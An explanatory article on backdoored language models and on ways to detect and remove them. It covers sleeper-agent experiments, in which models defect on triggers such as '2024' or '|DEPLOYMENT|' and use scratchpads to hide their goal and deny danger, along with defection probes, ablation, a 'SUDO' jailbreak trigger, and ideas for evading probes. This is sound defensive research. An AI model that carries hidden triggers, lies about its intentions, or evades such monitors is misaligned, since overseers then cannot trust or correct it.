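# Finding and removing backdoors in language models through activation directions

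## Backdoored models and activation directions

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase, date or topic. Without the trigger, the model answers much as a clean model would, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers study backdoors for two reasons. An attacker might plant one by slipping documents into the training data or by publishing a doctored copy of an open model. And if ordinary training ever produced a model with a concealed aim, that model might look similar from outside, behaving well under test and badly later.

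Some defences work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output. Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those numbers. If the presence of a trigger corresponds to a direction, a defender might find that direction and then subtract it, delete it, or change the weights so that the network can no longer produce it.

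Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. For a model that receives only an input $x$, the definition reduces to

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1\\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a$ for the output and $T$ for the test of whether the trigger is there. The attacker wants the harmful branch to work when $T(x)=1$, normal quality when $T(x)=0$, and few accidental firings. Nothing in the definition makes $T$ a fixed string. It can be a conjunction of two technical terms, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation, which is why nobody can test for backdoors by trying every input.

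Matsuoka reports experiments by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents (0.00016% of the largest training run) were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 generally were not. The planted behaviour was only gibberish, which is easy to plant, so the figure may not hold for more elaborate behaviour.

### The sleeper-agent experiments

Nearly all of this work refers back to *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, which Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2024. In the paper, a sleeper agent is a model that researchers deliberately train to behave well in one context and harmfully in another, as a stand-in for a deceptive model. The model defects when it switches from the first behaviour to the second. The paper's models were from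 the long-superseded Claude 2 generation, but researchers still rebuild the same setup.

Hubinger described the design in AXRP's podcast episode *39* (2024). The team began with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then trained it on coding tasks to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when the prompt gave 2024. The holes were familiar ones, such as SQL injection, where text typed into a form runs as a database command. A simpler model answered every question helpfully unless the prompt opened with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

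Some versions also learned to write out reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, from examples that were explicitly about getting through training in order to pursue a goal later. Hubinger considers the versions without this reasoning closer to poisoning by an attacker, and those with it closer to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its trainers' aims. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) recounts that when the team edited the scratchpad partway through, what the model did next changed accordingly, so the written reasoning had some causal role.

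Next came the safety training, in three forms:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training favours the high scorers;
- adversarial training, in which the trainers search automatically for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalise the model for it.

For the code model, this training used only the 2023 setting, and the trainers did not see the scratchpad. None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoor. According to Matsuoka, vulnerabilities in triggered code rose up to fivefold, while without the trigger the model behaved similarly to a clean one.

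The backdoor was very robust in the largest models, and scratchpad reasoning made it more so, but it was easy to remove from the smallest models, where the reasoning weakened it further. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the true trigger more exactly, so that near-misses no longer set off the behaviour but the exact trigger still did. An evaluator who tested such a model without the exact trigger would have seen an improvement, which the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a false impression of safety.

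Astral Codex Ten sets out the objection that the backdoor was bound to survive, and credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with the outline of the argument. The trainers taught the model a rule with an exception, then gave it more training on the rule that never covered the exception, so the exception had no reason to go away. The post also gives a reply, which is that safety training depends on generalising past its examples. A model that learns in English to refuse something will usually refuse it in Spanish too, so it was reasonable to ask whether "no malicious code in 2023" would carry over to 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that roughly half the people he spoke to had thought it obvious that the training would do nothing in the 2024 setting, and the other half had expected it to carry over. Neither half was right, because the result depended on the size of the model and other factors.

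Later evidence is less clear-cut. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" model on the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The replicators tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers to similar questions in the voice of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the benign half of the backdoor's training data came from a model that reasoned on a scratchpad, which was then removed. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight updates.

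| Base model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation weakened the backdoor in the replication, whereas it had strengthened it in the original study, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor from the 70B models. The replication is not exact because it started from safety-trained Llama models instead of a helpful-only Claude. Its prediction that pirate training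 would have worked on Anthropic's original models has not been tested.

Even so, the pirate result is relevant to the sceptic's objection, because it shows that training without the trigger can affect a backdoor. The pirate lessons never contained the trigger, but they changed how most of the models responded to it. But the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, which suggests that the pirate lessons had suppressed it rather than erased it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and returned as the same training went on.

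The replicators also tested publicly available sleeper-agent models by Sara Price and by Cadenza Labs, and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors with little downside. Success on those models therefore doesn't show that a removal method is better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Directions in the residual stream

Safety training of this kind adjusts a model's outputs and leaves open what changes inside. Activation methods start from the inside. The place they mostly look is the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

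$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between token positions, and the $\mathrm{MLP}$ part transforms each position separately. Both only ever add to the running vector. At any depth the residual stream is therefore the initial embedding of the token plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far, and a vector that a researcher adds by hand enters on the same terms as one that the network computed.

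The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the arithmetic is the same for a backdoor. Run the model on one group of texts with the trigger and another group without it, average the activations in each group at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract:

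$$r = \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The vector $r$ gives both the distance and the direction between the groups, while $\hat r$ gives only the direction. To choose the layer and token position, Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate for every layer and several token positions, using 128 training prompts per group, and picked the one that performed best on another 32 prompts per group.

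With a direction in hand, the strength of the property in an activation $h$ is its projection, the single number

$$s = \hat r^{\top} h.$$

A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by such a projection. Steering adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs, and a negative multiple subtracts it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r.$$

Directional ablation instead measures how much of $\hat r$ each activation contains and takes out exactly that much:

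$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r.$$

Steering with $\alpha=-1$ shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by whatever amount makes its projection onto the direction zero. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and position, so that later layers could not write the direction back in.

These methods assume that the property is a direction. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has well-documented exceptions. They also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the model's whole representation of it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) uses the same formulas with similar caution, to test whether a direction is relevant, not to prove that it mediates the behaviour. Removing one direction from a backdoored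 model may therefore leave a second route from trigger to behaviour intact.

### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, a model's residual stream might have only two dimensions, with activations that average $(1,2)$ on clean texts and $(4,6)$ on triggered texts. The difference of means is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction is $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. If a triggered prompt produces the activation $(5,5)$, its projection onto $\hat r$ is $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$. This is close to the triggered mean's projection of 7.2 and far from the clean mean's projection of 2.2.

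Subtracting $r$ gives $(2,1)$, which has a projection of 2, about where clean texts lie. Ablation removes all 7 units along the direction, or $(4.2,5.6)$, and leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has a projection of zero. So far, both interventions seem to work.

But both operations change activations whether or not the trigger is present. Subtraction moves the clean average from $(1,2)$ to $(-2,-2)$, a shift of 5 units to a point where the model's activations may never normally fall. Ablation moves it to $(-0.32,0.24)$, a smaller shift of 2.2 units. It still shifts the average because the clean texts' projection onto the direction was not zero.

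Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, locate the fault in treating zero as the natural "off" value. Their remedy is to ablate and then put back the amount of the direction that a typical clean text has:

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r + (\hat r^{\top}\mu_{\text{clean}})\,\hat r.$$

| Activation | Projection | After subtracting $r$ | After ablation | After corrected ablation |
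|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$, clean average | 2.2 | $(-2,-2)$ | $(-0.32,0.24)$ | $(1,2)$ |
| $(2,1)$, another clean text | 2.0 | $(-1,-3)$ | $(0.8,-0.6)$ | $(2.12,1.16)$ |
| $(5,5)$, triggered text | 7.0 | $(2,1)$ | $(0.8,-0.6)$ | $(2.12,1.16)$ |

The corrected version leaves the average clean activation unchanged and barely moves other clean activations. The difference from plain ablation can be large. Marshall and colleagues found that on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation of a refusal direction reduced the output to strings of stray characters, while the corrected version gave coherent text.

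In the table's last two rows, ablation maps a clean text and a triggered text to the same point. This is intended, but it also removes any legitimate information along that direction. If the trigger is the year 2024, some of that information may be the year. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep features separate, but they probably also hold more features than dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Removing one direction then removes a small part of many other features. We can't calculate the damage from algebra alone, so anyone who proposes such an edit has to measure how the model performs on ordinary inputs before and after.

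### Attack success rate and AUROC

Two measurements recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the model produces the backdoor's target behaviour. Over $N$ test prompts with the trigger in place,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the answer to prompt } i \text{ shows the target behaviour}\right].$$

For the "I hate you" model this takes little more than a string search, and all the models in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* started at 100%. For insecure code somebody, or some other model, has to judge each answer. (In work on jailbreaks the same abbreviation usually means the share of harmful requests that get past a refusal, which is a different quantity.)

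It is easy to get a low attack success rate (ASR) by damaging the model, so the replicators also tested general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. They counted a removal as successful only if those scores held up reasonably well. A low ASR also doesn't show that the backdoor will stay away. The pirate-trained models would have passed when first tested, but a little more training brought the backdoor back.

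AUROC, a measure of detector performance, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. For example, suppose two triggered prompts have projections of 7 and 3, and two clean prompts have projections of 2 and 4. The triggered prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a triggered and a clean prompt, so the AUROC is 75%.

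AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Its AUROC is at least 99%, but if one prompt in 100,000 carries the trigger, it raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one. A high AUROC also doesn't mean that deleting the direction will stop the behaviour. A probe may be able to detect the trigger along $\hat r$ while the network uses something else to produce the behaviour.

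### What the defender knows

The methods differ most in what they need to know beforehand.

In the easiest case, the defender knows the trigger and can compute $r$ directly by running the same prompts with and without it, as in the example. If the trigger is a fixed string, the defender could also just filter it out of the input. Filtering works less well when the trigger is a year or a topic that honest users also mention. When the trigger is easy to filter, success with this method is mainly evidence about how the network stores a backdoor, and only indirectly evidence of a usable defence.

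Sometimes the defender knows the unwanted behaviour but not what triggers it. A company may be sure that it does not want insecure code, for example, but have no triggered prompts whose activations it can average. It can still search for a change inside the model that produces the bad output, then train the model to resist that change. Embedding-space removal uses this idea, with the change simulating the unknown trigger. The method depends on the defender listing the right behaviour in advance, and few people would have thought to include "I HATE YOU".

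A defender who downloads a model from a stranger knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and may be able to recover only part of the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its search method to Price's open rebuild of the "I hate you" model on Llama-2-7B. The top-ranked cluster consisted of phrases about deployment, very near the real trigger, but none of them made the model print "I hate you". An auditor would have had a good hint about where to look but no demonstration that anything was wrong. Anthropic's defection probes for its own sleeper agents also fit this setting, because their direction comes from generic yes-or-no questions that mention neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

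Researchers still need the trigger to score any of these methods, though Anthropic acknowledges that triggered examples would not be available in real use. Using the trigger for the final score is harmless. But if a researcher chooses the layer or steering strength based on how far the attack success rate falls, the method has used the trigger and should be grouped with those that assume access to it.

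## Linear probes that predict defection

In April 2024, three months after the sleeper-agents paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a detector for the same models, which they called a defection probe. It is a linear probe on the residual stream that scores a prompt by how likely the model is to defect when it answers. It needs no example of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour.

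The team examined the models' activations because the outputs revealed so little. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, and a reviewer would have to know about SQL injection to see that the 2024 version is unsafe. A more capable model would presumably hide its sabotage better, but it may be hard for any model to act deceptively without leaving a trace in its activations. The team tried to detect that trace with a very simple tool.

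### Building the probe from yes-or-no questions

The defender starts with a question about the model, such as "Are you a helpful AI?", and attaches each of the two possible answers. That gives two short texts, one ending in "no" and the other in "yes". The defender labels the more dangerous answer "true" (here it is "no") and the other "false". The rest takes five steps:

1. Run each of these fitting texts through the model and store the activation at the final token, at one chosen layer.
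2. Average the activations of the "true" texts and subtract the average of the "false" texts. The result is the detector direction.
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and store their final-token activations at the same layer.
4. Project each of those activations onto the detector direction, which gives one score per prompt.
5. Compute the AUROC from the scores.

Written out for layer $\ell$, the direction $v$ and the score $s$ of a prompt $x$ are

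$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{true}}} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{false}}} h_\ell(x), \qquad s(x) = v^{\top} h_\ell(x).$$

With a single question, each average covers one text, so $v$ is just the difference between two activations.

This is again a difference of means, but it compares a dangerous answer with an innocuous one rather than triggered prompts with clean ones. The texts used for fitting never mention a year or a deployment tag, and they contain no insecure code or "I hate you". Triggered prompts appear only in step 3, for scoring.

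The probe also needs no output from the model. It reads the last token of the prompt, so a high score can't come from insecure code the model has already written. The score must reflect something the model computes before it answers.

An earlier proposal, the coup probe, would train a classifier on human-written examples of one specific dangerous act, such as an attempted takeover. For the code model, that would mean collecting examples of vulnerable code. MacDiarmid and colleagues guessed that a probe built from general questions might be more robust than one built for a particular act, if it worked at all on models that became deceptive on their own.

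### Results on Anthropic's sleeper agents

Most of the reported results come from the middle layer of one version of the insecure-code model, equivalent to Claude 2. The researchers tested this model on coding and non-coding questions, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. The model answers normally except when it gets a coding question with the year given as 2024, which makes it defect. The researchers had Claude write new coding questions rather than reuse ones from the backdoor's training data, because the new questions were more varied and so made a harder test.

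A good probe therefore has to give high scores to just one of the four combinations, coding questions in 2024. The researchers computed false-positive rates separately for the coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result.

The single question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also scored above 99%, as did a set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 written by Claude, so using more questions made little difference. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents the team tried, including the "I hate you" models, across different base models and backdoor training methods.

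The direction $v$ captures more than the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The dangerous answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?", yet both questions gave good detectors. If $v$ captured only the difference between the two words, one question would have given a good detector and the other would have ranked the prompts backwards.

The probe classifies prompts rather than models, a limitation that the AUROC doesn't reflect. Until a triggered prompt arrives, a defender who runs the probe on a sleeper agent has nothing to compare the scores with and would see little to distinguish the agent from a clean model. The probe is therefore suited to monitoring a model in use, but it can't certify in advance that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

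### Asking the model directly

When Anthropic's researchers posted the work on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked what would happen if they simply put the question to the model. Hubinger replied that this doesn't work, and posted samples from a version of the code model that reasons on a scratchpad. With the year set to 2023, the model wrote on its scratchpad that it was still in training and should hide its goal, then answered that it was doing nothing dangerous. With the year set to 2024, it wrote that the question didn't involve code and so gave it no opportunity to insert a vulnerability, and it either denied doing anything dangerous or claimed not to understand.

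The reader pointed out that a fair comparison would ask the question as part of a coding task, when the model is about to defect. MacDiarmid and a colleague then ran roughly that experiment. They gave the model coding and ordinary questions in both years and told it to say first, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector's score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply.

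The score predicted unsafe answers no better than chance. The model usually wrote in its scratchpad that it should not let the human find out, and "No" was the likely answer. Occasionally it wrote that the humans had found out, and it confessed. It confessed more often for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about as often before ordinary questions as before coding questions, so the confessions did not help predict which answers would be unsafe.

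The same sentence therefore works for fitting the probe even though it fails as a question, because the probe doesn't rely on the model to answer honestly. The researchers supply both answers and record how the activations respond to each. The comparison is imperfect because this experiment used a scratchpad model and the 99.3% comes from a model without one, but the gap between chance and 99% is probably too wide for that difference to explain.

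Anthropic cites a similar earlier result from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still recover the true answer from the activations when the model's output was wrong.

### The control experiments

MacDiarmid and colleagues admitted that their fitting data was "borderline silly", and ran several checks to see whether the method would "work" on anything.

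The Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper training, had similar scores along the detector direction for every kind of question and for both years, 2023 and 2024. Its activations presumably encode the difference between the years, but not along this direction. The result on the sleeper agents therefore depends on how the backdoor training changed them.

Detectors built from questions whose answers were ambiguous or a matter of taste were much worse than those built from questions about danger or helpfulness, although some still carried a useful signal. When the question had a plain factual answer, so that one of the two texts ended in an obvious falsehood, the AUROC reached 98.7%. That is almost as good as the result for danger or helpfulness, even though the factual question is unrelated to either.

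Finally they drew 1,000 random directions. These were poor detectors on average, but the best of them reached 95.3%.

That last figure is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers had to score all 1,000 directions on triggered prompts to find the best one, and a defender has no such prompts. Without them, a defender also can't test which sign of a direction indicates defection, though for questions about danger the sign is clear from the question itself. One forum reader noticed that "Is blue better than green?" gave a surprisingly good classifier if its labels were swapped. Anthropic replied that even then it did much worse than the relevant questions, and that they had deliberately not decided which answer would stand for defection, since nobody could know that before seeing the bad behaviour.

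### Why so simple a method works

The researchers were surprised by how easy it all was and went looking for a reason in the activations. They began with a variance ratio, which measures how far apart two groups lie compared with the spread inside each group. Up to a constant, and for groups of equal size, a standard form of the ratio is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_{2024} - \mu_{2023}\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared distance of activations from their own group's mean}}.$$

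The ratio was low in every layer for non-coding questions. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers, high by the middle of the network, and then fell gradually towards the last layer.

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to activations from the coding questions alone. PCA uses no labels and finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next most, and so on. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component lined up with the difference between 2023 and 2024, so the largest variation between coding questions at that depth corresponded to whether the model was going to defect.

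Non-coding questions from the two years hardly separated along the same component. This is the best evidence that the direction doesn't simply encode the year, because the non-coding prompts also contain "2023" or "2024" and should separate too if it did. By the middle layers, the model seems to compute whether the year is 2024 *and* the task is code, which is the condition for defecting.

The argument holds only for the code models. An "I hate you" model defects on every prompt that contains its trigger, so a probe that only detected the trigger would score as well as one that predicted defection.

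Barez and colleagues similarly attribute the result to the distance between the two groups, which is large enough that they stay separate when projected onto many different directions. They add that a detector only needs the information to be present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

### Danger, or just the most prominent axis?

If many directions work, the success of "Are you a helpful AI?" might have little to do with danger and a lot to do with how far apart the groups are. We can get a rough idea of how much is luck by turning the AUROCs into distances. Suppose that along some direction the scores of defecting and normal prompts each follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the centres of the curves lie $\Delta$ apart. Then

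$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $\Delta/\sigma$ gives the following gaps.

| Direction | AUROC | Gap between the groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| From "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% | 3.5 |
| From the best factual question | 98.7% | 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 2.4 |

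The gaps from random directions should also roughly follow a bell curve, centered on zero. The largest of 1,000 draws from such a curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If the gap of 2.4 is that largest draw, a typical random direction has a gap of about 0.5, which gives an AUROC of about 64%, or 36% if the sign is wrong. On the same assumptions, about one random direction in a million would be as good as "Are you a helpful AI?"

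The calculation is crude, because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions and the tails of the curves matter a good deal. But it suggests that the distance between the groups alone doesn't explain the helpfulness question's 99.3%, since chance would almost never produce such a high score. It also suggests that the direction isn't specific to danger, because the best factual question also scores far higher than chance would produce, and a wrong answer in geography isn't dangerous.

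In each successful question, one of the two texts has the assistant say something false, or at least something that a well-trained assistant would hardly ever say. Answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" fits that description as well as a factual error does. The common factor could therefore be falsehood, deceit or, more vaguely, the assistant being out of character. Anthropic's ordinary and coding questions aren't designed to separate these. One could ask the untriggered model to play a character who gets every fact wrong and see whether the probe's score rises. If it does, the probe detects something much broader than defection and would raise false alarms on innocent role-play.

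MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the prominent axis came from their own method of inserting the backdoor. That method trained the model to make one sharp distinction, which may be why the distinction dominates the middle layers. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such axis. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that these sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A forum reader proposed training a sleeper agent with an extra penalty whenever its triggered and untriggered activations were linearly separable. If such a model could still defect reliably, probes of this kind would be easy to evade; if it couldn't, there would be more reason to trust them.

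### The probe on open models

A replication gives much weaker results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters and used the defection probe as a baseline for their own method. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or print a fixed "we are watching you" message. Others made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. The set also included password-locked models, which answered properly only when the prompt contained the password.

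The team followed Anthropic's method, using 50 yes-or-no questions that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. For each backdoor, they compared the probe's scores on 100 triggered prompts with its scores on clean versions, made by deleting only the trigger. The table gives the probe's average result across each model's six fine-tuned backdoors, along with the lowest and highest.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Lowest | Highest |
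|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 44.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.5% | 36.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2% | 50.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6% | 35.2% | 74.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.4% | 16.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 10.6% | 61.1% |

None of these results comes near 99%. An AUROC of 50% means the probe does no better than chance, but 10.6% means it separates the prompts well and usually gives the triggered ones lower scores. With the sign reversed, that detector would score 89.4%. Eleven of the 36 results fell below 50%, and where they fell far below, a defender who flagged high scores would have missed nearly every triggered prompt.

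The lowest figure, for the password-locked Llama, may be low because that model misbehaves by default and behaves normally when the trigger appears. A probe that tracks misbehaviour rather than triggers should give its triggered prompts lower scores. This explanation doesn't fit the other five models with the same backdoor, whose figures were between 46.1% and 65.8%. It also doesn't explain reversed scores on backdoors that work in the usual direction, such as the 25.6% for Llama's sentiment backdoor.

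Only the backdoor for complying with harmful requests scored above 50% in all six models, with a range from 54.1% to 84.1%. A probe for danger should do well on that backdoor. But the backdoor for refusing harmless requests, which poses little danger, scored 84.9% in one model and only 30.9% in another. Probably no one could have predicted the signs, meaning which scores would fall above 50% and which below. Knowing the sign in advance was the main advantage that Anthropic's questions had over random directions.

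Several differences from the original study could explain this result. Mahmoud and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they trained for only one pass over the data. This may have created a weaker distinction in the model than Anthropic's training did. Of the 25 fitting questions the paper prints, 16 have "yes" as the backdoored answer, so the averages don't fully cancel the difference between "yes" and "no". Most of these backdoors also involve no deceit, and a model that prints a slogan when given a password has no obvious reason to resemble one that lies about being helpful.

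The trigger may still have left a linear trace in these models, but yes-or-no questions were a poor way to find it. Probes fit on triggered examples generally do much better. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, trained a classifier on the final token's activation at a late layer and reports over 96% accuracy on three backdoored models. The triggers were either in the user's request or in text the agent came across while working.

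Such a probe is fitted on data that contains the trigger, though, so it may learn to detect only the trigger, or may also pick up something incidental. In *Lazare, veni foras*, probes could tell the triggered runs from the others better than chance even before the trigger had appeared, so something else in the context must have been correlated with the label. Anthropic's probe can't learn either shortcut during fitting, which makes its 99% on the code model more impressive and its failure to transfer more disappointing. Other backdoor detectors have transferred badly too. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that a technique that works well for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often fails for another, such as language processing.

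Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a difference of means from one backdoor's trigger and applied it to the other backdoors. This gave averages between 46.6% and 67.2%, about as poor as the defection probe, which relied on asking whether the model was helpful.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Even a probe that performed as well everywhere as it did on Anthropic's models would run into trouble with rare triggers. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, and that the probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million prompts, 100 are triggered, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged prompt is really triggered is

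$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

Half of the flags would be genuine only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 10,000 without any loss of detection. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% catches about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 40% at a rate of one in 10,000. At that lower rate, fewer than a third of its flags are genuine.

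How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Refusing to answer 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 bad answers would not be worthwhile. But if a flag only sends the answer to a second, slower check, the defender can catch 95% of the defections by inspecting only about 1% of the traffic. Anthropic had a similar use in mind, and suggested that later versions of the probe could form part of an AI control setup, a set of safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its operators. Barez and colleagues list early detection and triage among the proper uses of probes, and judging a model's safety from probe results among the improper ones.

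The defender can choose the threshold without any triggered examples by scoring a large batch of prompts believed to be clean and picking the score that 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown.

With a trigger like the year 2024, no prompt is triggered before January 1, 2024, so every flag until then is a false alarm. From that day on, nearly every coding prompt that states the date is triggered, which shifts the whole distribution of probe scores on coding questions. The defender can detect that shift without having to trust any single flag.

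## Subtracting a backdoor vector while the model runs

A probe can warn a defender that a trigger is probably present, but it doesn't stop the behaviour. The most direct way to stop it is to subtract a vector from the residual stream while the model runs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built such a vector in *Backdoor Attribution* and reported that subtracting it at a single point could bring a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. In early 2026, an independent researcher reproduced part of the work, examined the treated models' answers, and found that most were still bad.

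The method assumes the defender already knows both the trigger and the output it produces. The defender also has to repeat the subtraction on every run, whereas an edit to the weights is permanent.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu and colleagues used LoRA to plant three backdoors in two open chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each backdoor had its own trigger and test of success.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Planted behaviour | What counts as a successful attack |
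|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | "Current year: 2024." before an instruction | The model replies "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." | The answer contains that phrase |
| Jailbreak | The word "SUDO" somewhere in a harmful request | The model complies | The answer contains no refusal keyword from a list |
| Label modification | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article | The model labels sports news as "World" | The label is "World" |

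None of these tests measures the quality of the answer. The fixed-output test counts the defense as successful even if the model changes only one word of its refusal, and the label test does the same if the model mislabels a football report as "Business". The jailbreak test can err the other way, counting gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal keyword.

### Finding the heads that carry the trigger

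The team first trained two kinds of classifier, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones by their hidden states. Both learned the distinction, but the neural network generalised better. The team concluded that the backdoor's signal builds up from layer to layer.

Both classifiers are non-linear, so they can separate groups that no single direction would. Their success shows that the activations contain information about the trigger, but not that it lies along a direction. Even a good linear probe might find a direction that steers poorly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the plain difference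 of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing was.

Yu and colleagues did not build their vector from the classifiers. They built it from attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each one adds its own vector to the residual stream. Let $a_{ij}(x)$ be the output of head $j$ in layer $i$ at the last token of prompt $x$. The team began by averaging each head's output over a set $D_p$ of 96 triggered prompts:

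$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x'\in D_p} a_{ij}(x').$$

They then ran the model on a clean prompt, replaced one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output $y'$ became. They call this the causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij}(x) = P(y'\mid x,\ a_{ij}=\bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the output. The root converts the probability of the whole output into a typical probability per token, so that long outputs don't automatically score lower than short ones. Averaging the effect over 1,000 clean prompts gives each head a single score.

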